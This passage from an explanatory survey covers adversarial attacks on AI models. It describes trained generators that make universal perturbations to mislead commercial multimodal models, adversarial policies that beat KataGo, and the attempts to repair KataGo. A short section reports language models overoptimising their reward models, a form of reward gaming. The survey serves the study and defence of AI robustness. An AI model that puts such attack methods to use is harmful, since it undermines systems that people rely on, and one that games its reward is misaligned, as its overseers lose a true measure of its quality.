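Suppose there are only two goals, and the beach has a similarity of 0.6 to the picture with its own noise and 0.2 to the other picture. If τ is 1, the fraction is 60% and the loss is 0.51. If τ is 0.1, the fraction is 98% and the loss is 0.02, which leaves the generator little room to reduce it further on this pair. Training starts with a high τ and lowers it, which puts more weight on the wrong pictures closest to the goal.

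The program also adds each noise pattern to several different pictures in the same step. The generator doesn't receive these pictures as input, so it has to produce noise that makes the encoder represent the result as "beach" whichever picture the noise is added to. In effect, it makes a universal perturbation for each goal image.

The training pictures don't need labels, because each one serves as its own goal. Zhang and colleagues could therefore train on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million pictures from the web. They then adapted the generator to smaller collections of captioned pictures, using two additional surrogates in some versions.

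One test measured how often a caption search matched the altered picture to the caption of the goal image. On a CLIP model that was not among the surrogates, the best version of AnyAttack put a correct caption first for 14.8% of pictures and in the top ten for 48.0%. The best competing methods, which search separately for how to alter each image, reached 6.8% and 27.8%. In another test, the target model had to judge whether a sentence follows from a picture. AnyAttack scored 44.8%, compared with 24.8% for the best competing method. The paper also reports that the attack "seamlessly transfers" to commercial models from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

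### DarkLLM: a written instruction as the goal

With AnyAttack, the attacker needs a picture of the goal. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker describe it in a sentence. A small language model with one or two billion parameters receives an instruction, for example to make a multimodal model see a dog chewing on an object, and outputs a short text containing a special marker for the kind of attack. A generator then combines the language model's internal numbers at that marker with random numbers to produce the noise. Although the instruction refers to "this image", the noise depends only on the words and the random numbers, so here too one pattern should work on any picture.

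The system has a separate generator for each kind of attack. Besides targeted attacks, it can make a CLIP-type model misread a picture without aiming for a particular wrong answer, stop a segmentation model from outlining objects, or do both with one pattern. When Sun and colleagues trained all the attacks together, the untargeted ones improved faster and dominated the shared language model, and the targeted ones got worse. So they trained the targeted attack first and froze its generator before adding the others.

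The surrogates were two CLIP models for targeted attacks, sixteen models for untargeted attacks, and two versions of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) for segmentation. SAM outlines an object that a user clicks on or draws a box around. The training pictures came from ImageNet and CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, and the goals came from a third captioned collection. The paper reports roughly a billion samples for its large-scale training, but the passes it lists for the main run total only about 100 million.

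The targeted test used 100 pictures and a budget of 16/255. Each target model described the altered picture and the goal image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as success. The table compares the larger version of DarkLLM with two of the four AnyAttack versions tested and with M-Attack, which runs a new search for each picture using the same two surrogates as DarkLLM.

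| Target model | AnyAttack, weakest version | AnyAttack, best version | DarkLLM | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 60% | 67.7% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 59% | 64.6% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 53% | 58.6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 44% | 63.6% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 46% | 60.6% | 69% |

The pass mark is low, since the rating instructions define scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme with different descriptions. On GPT-4o, DarkLLM's average similarity over all pictures was 0.28. The successes therefore averaged at most 0.41, even if every failure scored zero, and the limit is about the same for the other four models. A typical success moved the description towards the goal's theme without reproducing the goal. With 100 pictures, differences of a few points between methods could also be due to chance.

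In untargeted attacks, DarkLLM removed an average of 76.5% of the accuracy of four CLIP models across seven datasets, the same as the best earlier universal method. But it lowered the caption score of LLaVA, a multimodal model that writes captions, by only 19%.

### When training pays

Training is worthwhile once the searches it replaces would have cost more:

number of attacks to break even = cost of training ÷ (cost of one search − cost of one pass through the generator)

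Training one of the universal perturbations of 2016 on 10,000 images takes at most 10,000 searches per pass, and fewer as the pattern improves, because the program skips images that the pattern already misleads. If training needed five passes, it would take at most as many searches as attacking 50,000 images one at a time. With 500 training images, that number drops to 2,500, but the pattern then fails on most pictures.

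*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several recent search methods for attacking multimodal models take between 79 and 284 seconds per image on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Sun and colleagues trained DarkLLM on eight H200 data-centre processors but give no training time. If training took a week, it would use 1,344 processor-hours, and the break-even point would be between about 17,000 and 61,000 searches. The true number would be several times higher, because an H200 is considerably faster and more expensive than an RTX 4090. If training took a day, the number would be a seventh as large.

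This calculation assumes that the attacker would otherwise search separately for each picture. An attacker with the same goal for a million pictures can instead compute one pattern and reuse it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small set of sample pictures for each goal. Using several pictures matters because a pattern fitted to only one tends to depend on that picture's details, such as a shadow that can pass for part of a cat, and then fails on others. AnyAttack and DarkLLM therefore reach the break-even point only for an attacker with tens of thousands of different goals, and few attackers have that many.

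Lu and colleagues also offer a compromise that requires less computation. They learn a good starting pattern from many goals, then adjust it for each new one. Fifty steps from this start worked about as well as, or better than, 300 steps from scratch. If learning the start took 100,000 steps, the 250 steps saved per goal would make up for that after 400 goals.

An attacker also has to consider timing and success rate. Someone altering live video can't spend 79 seconds on each frame, so they need the noise beforehand. But M-Attack succeeded more often than DarkLLM on all five models in the table. That matters to an attacker who needs one particular picture to work, though hardly to one who can produce thousands of altered pictures and discard the failures.

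### Overfitting to the surrogate

Some of what a generator learns misleads only the models it was trained on, called surrogates. DarkLLM's segmentation attack, for example, was much weaker against a model that wasn't a surrogate. Segmentation can be measured by the overlap between the model's outline of an object and the correct one. When users clicked on objects in a standard set of scenes, the attack cut the overlap from 50.3% to 2.9% for SAM-Base, a surrogate, but only from 53.6% to 21.5% for SAM-Huge, a larger related model that wasn't one. When users drew boxes instead, SAM-Huge's overlap fell from 74.5% to 46.9%.

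Sun and colleagues traced some of the overfitting to the loss. Losses that made the generator match exact output values caused it to overfit to one version of SAM, while a loss that only pushed the output for each pixel towards "background" transferred better. Adding surrogates also helps. AnyAttack's average retrieval score against a larger CLIP model rose from 17.3% to 33.7% with the two extra surrogates, one of which had the same basic design as the target. But training with more surrogates takes more compute, and if the operator switches to a model that the generator is bad at misleading, the attacker may have to train the generator again, whereas a search program only needs a different surrogate for its next run.

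AnyAttack's claim of transfer to commercial models has not held up well in independent testing. Nie and colleagues found that it succeeded on an average of 2.1% of images across ten commercial models, while their own search method reached 77.1%. They used a stricter similarity threshold for success, 0.5, and most of their target models were newer. The threshold can't fully explain AnyAttack's low success rate, because its average similarity was also low, at 0.06, compared with 0.18 to 0.25 for the best AnyAttack version in Sun and colleagues' test.

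The choice of version may explain more. The best and weakest versions in the table differed only in the loss used to adapt the generator. The weakest used the loss that AnyAttack recommends for captioning, which is the task in both comparisons. If Nie and colleagues followed that recommendation, the two sets of results roughly agree. The favourable figures come from a paper that shares authors with AnyAttack, and they depend on a version that an attacker following AnyAttack's advice would not have picked.

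## Can a trained opponent mislead a system that makes decisions?

An attacker can edit a classifier's input, but often can't edit the input of a system that chooses actions, such as a game program, a trading program or a robot. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trader whose orders to an exchange appear in the market data that a rival's trading program reads, but who can't alter anyone else's orders. Similarly, a pedestrian can add to what a car's camera records, but can't make a building disappear from the picture.

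An adversarial policy is an agent trained to mislead one particular opponent by how it acts in their shared environment. It has no perturbation budget because the rules of the game or the laws of physics already limit what it can do.

### Reinforcement learning against a frozen opponent

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a reward when things go well, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before the reward. When two agents learn at once, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. The attacker avoids this by playing against a frozen copy of the target, whose weights stay the same throughout. The target then becomes part of the adversary's surroundings, like gravity or friction:

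next state = T(s, a, b), where b is the target's action in state s

Here s is the current state of the game, a is the adversary's action, and T stands for the rules or the physics. The target's way of choosing b never changes, so apart from chance, the next state depends only on s and a. Training looks for the behaviour that maximises the average of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more. The reward is the target's failure. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries a positive reward at the end of each game they won, a negative one for a loss or a draw, and nothing in between.

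This is a black-box attack because the attacker needs to see only the target's actions. Freezing the target is also realistic, since operators of safety-critical systems usually leave a model unchanged after testing it.

Such training tends to find a strategy that beats the frozen program but is poor in general, as an example from rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the frozen program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 point and a loss −1, playing paper against it earns 0.25 points a game on average, rock earns nothing and scissors loses 0.25. The adversary soon learns to play only paper. It then beats the frozen program on average, but it loses every game to anyone who always plays scissors. The frozen program would beat that person on average.

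The 0.25 points measure the frozen program's exploitability, or how much the strongest possible opponent against it can gain compared with perfect play on both sides. Computing this exactly requires searching the whole game, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed training an opponent and measuring how well it does instead. Such an opponent can show that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, that proves little, because a better-trained opponent might succeed.

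### Robots that fall over without being touched

Gleave and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots in three kinds of game. In one, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid blocks the way. In another, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other defends the goal. The third is sumo wrestling, with either humanoids or four-legged "ants". Other researchers had trained the targets by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. In this case, each agent played against older versions of its opponent. That training took at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

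In the blocking game, the adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The penalty-kick adversary didn't stand up either. In humanoid sumo, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the two other sumo targets, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

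A target might fail only because it has never seen an opponent lying down. Gleave and colleagues tested this with one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in sumo and the blocking game, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to beat the target there, but they won 30% to 50% of penalty kicks. Controls of this kind matter even more in teams. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a cooperating team fails far more often when one member acts at random, so the team's failure doesn't show that an adversary misled the other members.

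In the most informative test, Gleave and colleagues prevented the runner from seeing its opponent, the blocker. They replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game and ran the same opponents again.

| Blocker | Games won when the runner sees the blocker | Games won when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

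The runner did worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but it became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner observed, and hardly ever by blocking it.

The adversaries did much worse in ant sumo, where the target observes 15 numbers for the opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that targets are easier to mislead when the attacker controls more of what they observe. The evidence is thin because it covers only two body types, and the four-legged ant may simply be harder to topple.

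Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against the adversary. It then lost only about 10% of games to that adversary, but it also lost its skill against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept most of its skill. When they ran the attack again, new adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as before. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the retraining may have stopped the confusion and left tripping as the easiest way to win.

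### The attack on KataGo

These robots were clumsy by human standards, and stronger players might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human professional.

KataGo combines a neural network with a look-ahead search. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore how the game might continue, and each step of the search is called a visit. KataGo learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computation on one V100, a data-centre processor.

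The adversary has a similar design, but its training differs in three ways:

- It plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When its search looks ahead, it takes KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. An ordinary program would predict them with its own network, which would be a poor guide to a very different opponent. The attacker must therefore be able to submit positions to KataGo's network, but doesn't need the weights.
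- It starts with random weights and would lose every game against the full program. Training begins with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moves on to a stronger one whenever the adversary wins often enough. Once it beats the newest network without search, KataGo's visits gradually increase.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It lured KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

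They repeated the attack on the patched program. This time training took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of what KataGo's own training had used, and produced a different strategy, known as the cyclic attack. The adversary used 600 visits for each of its moves, while KataGo used up to ten million:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
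| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The last two rates are uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but the decline from 97.3% is clear. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but not by enough to be a practical defence.

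The adversary is not a strong Go player. As in rock-paper-scissors, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and most humans who play Go beat the adversary. Timbers and colleagues had found something similar with a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which KataGo's training is modelled. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers adversary won 90% of games against the AlphaZero copy when the copy played without search, and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

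### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point beside it.

In the cyclic attack, the adversary first places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the adversary then builds a larger wall around the ring. The ring now lies between the adversary's stones, and it comes close to capture as the last empty points beside it fill up. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo loses so many stones in the capture that it loses the game.

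A person can see this coming, and a novice can learn the defence from a few minutes' explanation. KataGo can't, probably because it had hardly ever met the situation. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attack, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little practice with them, and that what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well. Rings also come in a huge number of varieties, differing in size, whether they enclose empty space, how many free points each group has, and whether the stones inside could survive on their own.

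Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary was still planning its moves as if it were playing KataGo, and a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against superhuman programs.

People transferred the strategy far more successfully. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and used its method without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would hardly ever lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more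 programs.

Professionals and hobbyists had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, the developer reported that two months of this training had dramatically changed how the network evaluated many such positions. By May 2023, KataGo with only 32 visits won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

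In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this repair over a longer period and tried two others. By their standards, a robust program should not make losing mistakes that a human would avoid, and an attacker should need a great deal of compute to train an adversary that beats it. Go ought to be a favourable case, because the programs are far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and winning against any opponent is already the goal of training.

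The networks from December 2023 and May 2024 each had more than twice as much practice with cyclic positions as the one from May 2023, but new cyclic adversaries still beat them. Another adversary, trained with 6% of the compute used to train the December network, found a weakness in that network unrelated to rings. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board, and here the rule blocks KataGo's recapture, which saves a group of the adversary's stones that was otherwise lost. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions for these positions didn't change when the rule was changed. The developer's best guess is that the same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters, so the network learned to ignore the rule.

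Tseng and colleagues tried their own repair. They trained KataGo against the cyclic adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. With 256 visits, each new version soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it had trained with, and it still resisted earlier ones. The next adversary usually found another kind of ring. To people, the differences between these rings are subtle, and the new ones are no harder to defend against.

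In the remaining attempt, Tseng and colleagues changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits but had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. This makes self-play the main suspected cause, since a program that only plays its equal may never explore such positions.

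The table shows results from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*, the plain-language account by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute where several of the researchers work.

| Target | Adversary | Target's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
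| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic, not part of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

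The adversaries' win rate was higher in May 2024 than in December 2023, but the adversaries differed too, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. All the repairs made attacks harder. The arms race helped most against new adversaries. One of these won 4% of its games, although it had trained with less than 5% of its target's compute. The last adversary of the arms race still won 26% of its games against a KataGo that searched deeply.

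Training KataGo to resist a known attack takes little compute. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a full repair may be possible with a large enough collection of attacks, if someone finds a faster way to produce attacks. They also suggest training with a varied population of opponents, and programs that keep learning while an attacker is probing them.

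*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary's attacks succeeded 70.44% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% of the time against the mixed one. Both networks were small and had learned from human games. The test drew on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so it measures resistance to a known attack. The repaired versions of KataGo had also achieved that. The newest KataGo network in any of these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests can't show how later versions would do.

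### When nobody intends an attack

Training one model against another can exploit the second model's weaknesses even if no one is looking for them. Developers often improve a language model with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The language model learns to produce answers that score well, so the reward model is in the same position as the frozen KataGo. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this training affects the quality of answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large, fixed reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As the language model moved further from its starting point, its score from the smaller model kept rising. Its score from the large one rose at first, levelled off and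 then fell as the answers got worse. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak and reduced the later decline. Gao and colleagues suggest that optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

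## Why does an input made for one model fool another?

An attacker who works on a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, which may not resemble the target's. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they agree, from 1 if they are the same, through 0 if they are perpendicular, to −1 if they are opposite. For two random directions in n dimensions, the cosine averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for an input of 10,000 numbers. Two unrelated directions in high dimensions are therefore almost perpendicular, which is why random changes had so little effect in the earlier linear example.

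Larger cosines hardly ever arise by chance. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use the following bound:

probability that the cosine is at least t away from zero ≤ 2 × exp(−(n − 1)t²/2)

When n = 10,000, two random directions have a cosine of 0.05 or more, positive or negative, less than once in 100,000 tries, and a cosine of 0.2 or more less than once in 10⁸⁶. If separately trained models had unrelated gradients, a change made for one would have almost no effect on another. Attacks do transfer, so something must make the gradients point in similar directions.

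### How much of the damage carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how the damage depends on that agreement. Close to a given image, the rise in the target's loss is roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times the target's slope for that pixel. An attacker who has only a surrogate, and a budget ε on the Euclidean length of the change, spends the whole budget along the surrogate's gradient. The sum then becomes:

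rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. An attacker with the target's weights can use the target's own gradient, which makes cos θ equal to 1, so ε times the gradient length is the most anyone can achieve as long as the approximation holds.

If the target's gradient has length 5 and the change to the input has length ε = 1, an attacker with full access can raise the target's loss by 5. An attacker using a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's can raise it by 1. A random change in 10,000 dimensions shifts the loss by about 0.05, and half the time the shift is downwards. If the target changes its answer once its loss has risen by 2, the attacker with full access needs a change of length 0.4, the attacker with the surrogate needs one of length 2, and random noise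 would need a length of about 40. A surrogate can therefore be a poor copy of the target and still be useful, provided the attacker can make a larger change.

When the budget limits each pixel separately, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The damage then depends on how often those signs match the target's, with more weight on pixels where the target's slope is steeper. If the signs match for pixels that make up 60% of the target's total slope, the changes to the remaining pixels offset 40 of those 60 points, so the attack does 20% of the damage it would do if every sign matched.

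### A surrogate that changes with its training data

The formula describes a single short step, but a search takes many steps and ends near a peak in the surrogate's loss. That peak may exist only because of the particular examples the surrogate learned from. Demontis and colleagues therefore add a third factor to gradient length and alignment: the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attacked input across surrogates retrained on fresh samples of the same kind of data.

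Suppose three retrained copies of one surrogate each have a loss of 3 on the altered input, while three copies of another have losses of 9, 0 and 0. The average loss is 3 for both surrogates, but the variance is 0 for the first and 18 for the second. The input fools only one copy of the second surrogate, even though the three copies differ only in their training examples. An independently built target is likely to resemble the two copies that the input doesn't fool.

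Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the target and surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images and never queried the target. Their models ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Regularisation penalises large weights, which makes a model's output change more smoothly. The strongly regularised models had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better than the weakly regularised ones. They also had less variable losses and made better surrogates, even when the attacker had only a fifth of the surrogate training data. Transferred attacks achieved a larger share of a direct attack's effect when the two models' gradients were more closely aligned.

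They repeated the experiments on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a malicious app, at most 30 of them, and found the same pattern. However, random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, were easy to mislead on digits, where the attack changed nearly every pixel and so affected at least one test in almost every tree. They held up much better on malware, where only a few features changed. In the study's face recognition experiments, the attacker corrupted the training data instead of altering inputs. The level of regularisation made no significant difference to transfer there, possibly because each training set had only 300 examples.

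These were small models with two labels each. Gradient lengths are also comparable only between models of the same type. On the digits, for example, the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to mislead. An attacker also can't measure the cosine without access to the target. The formula is more useful for explaining why a transfer worked than for predicting whether one will. It doesn't explain why the cosine is so much larger than chance, and researchers disagree about the reason.

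### Near-linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest explanation in 2014, when they argued that neural networks behave almost linearly. A linear classifier trained on two different samples of the same data ends up with nearly the same weights. If every network resembles that classifier, they all share its gradient, so an input altered to fool one can also fool the others.

This predicts that changes made for a linear model should mislead more complicated ones, and they often do. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) shifted inputs along the line from the average of one class to the average of the other. Finding that direction requires no information about any model. The shift misleads linear classifiers by design, and the paper showed by proof and experiment that it can also mislead quadratic ones. *Understanding and Enhancing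 the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared surrogates in tests on digits. The best was a network with no hidden layers, which is a linear classifier. Its adversarial examples misled deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time, while those made on a network with eight hidden layers misled the other networks 29% to 31% of the time.

Two findings count against near-linearity as the whole explanation. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit data on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so vulnerable models trained for the same task don't necessarily share their weaknesses. Wu and colleagues averaged the gradients of large image networks over many slightly noisy copies of an image. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging should barely change the gradient of a nearly linear network.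 Instead, the averaged gradient pointed noticeably closer to the target model's gradient than the original did. The networks' loss surfaces must therefore be rough at small scales, even if their broad slopes are similar.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

An image usually has many adversarial directions, and two models may have some in common. To count them, Tramèr and colleagues looked for directions that are all perpendicular to one another and all effective. If a direction must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient to change the model's answer, the largest possible number is:

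number of directions = 1/α², rounded down, and never more than the number of inputs

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between a gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If each cosine is α = 0.2, each square is 0.04, so the set can contain up to 25 directions.

One test used two fully connected digit-recognition networks and allowed changes of Euclidean length 5, equivalent to shifting all 784 pixels by about 0.18. On average, 44 directions of change per image misled the surrogate, the network used to find them, and about 25 of these also misled the target. Random mixtures of the directions, at the same length, misled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two convolutional networks, the more usual design for images, shared far fewer directions. About 15 misled the surrogate and only about 2 of those also misled the target, although random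 mixtures still misled the target 63% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that larger sets of adversarial directions are more likely to overlap, but size alone can't account for the overlap they found. Two 44-dimensional flat spaces placed at random in a 784-dimensional space would almost certainly meet only at the original image. The shared directions are good evidence that the models are related, but they don't show the cause.

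The same study measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries lie by recording how far a test image had to move in a straight line before each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. This was true in adversarial directions, in random ones, and towards real images of another class. For one pair of networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. An attacker who moves the image about a fifth further than the surrogate's boundary will therefore often cross both. When the target had been adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which a change of length 5 still covers easily.

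### Transfer is not symmetric

Close boundaries can't fully explain why attacks transfer, because the distance between two boundaries is the same in both directions, while transfer rates can differ. Wu and colleagues tested standard ImageNet networks with a limit on pixel changes of 15 out of 255. Adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 misled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, but those made on VGG-13 misled DenseNet-121 in only 15.9%. Between VGG-13 and its close relative VGG-16, the rate was over 90% both ways.

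The formula allows transfer to be stronger in one direction than the other because it uses only the target's gradient length, although the cosine is the same both ways. If two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.2 and lengths of 5 and 2, a change with ε = 1 made on the second model raises the first's loss by 1, while one made on the first raises the second's by 0.4. A rough surrogate loss may also contribute, since a search on it ends on peaks that other models don't have. Searches on two models also finish at different points, where the gradients may align differently. Wu and colleagues did not determine how much each of these contributes.

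### Predictive features that people don't use

The accounts so far say how models resemble one another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. A feature, in their sense, is any number that one can compute from an image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f whose average is zero, they define:

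useful: the average of y × f(x) is above zero

robustly useful: the average is still above zero after an attacker has changed every x, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as small as possible

A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the label, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Suppose photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack. A classifier gains accuracy by relying on the texture, and an attacker can add it to a photograph of a dog with a change that nobody sees. Models trained on similar photographs would all learn to rely on the texture, so the same change would mislead them all.

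To test whether adversarial changes really contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they picked a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule that turned, say, every "dog" into "cat".
3. They made a small change to the picture so that the classifier gave it the new label. To a person, the dog still looked like a dog.
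4. They filed the altered picture under the new label and discarded the original.
5. They trained a fresh network on the altered pictures alone.
6. They tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New, at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New, by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

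Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the more telling result because everything a person can see in that training set is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore call dogs "cat" and score below chance. The fresh network had never seen a correctly labelled picture, and it could have learned to recognise dogs only from the small changes that made other animals count as "dog".

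Ilyas and colleagues then used a ResNet-50 to make the altered pictures with fixed-rule labels, and trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones whose normally trained versions were misled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared non-robust features, though five designs is a small sample.

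One objection to the random-label result is that the changes may have added traces of visible features, which a network could learn from. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it accounts for a small part of the accuracy. It can't explain the fixed-rule result, where visible features mislead the network. A more serious limit is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* acknowledges this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". They weaken the claim that non-robust features cause all adversarial examples, but they fit the claim about transfer rather well, since the examples without useful features were the ones that failed to transfer.

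The theory can also allow for attacks that transfer better in one direction than the other. If one model relies mostly on features that a second model also uses, while the second has many of its own, attacks should transfer better from the first to the second than the reverse. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference between DenseNet and VGG.

### Features that share space

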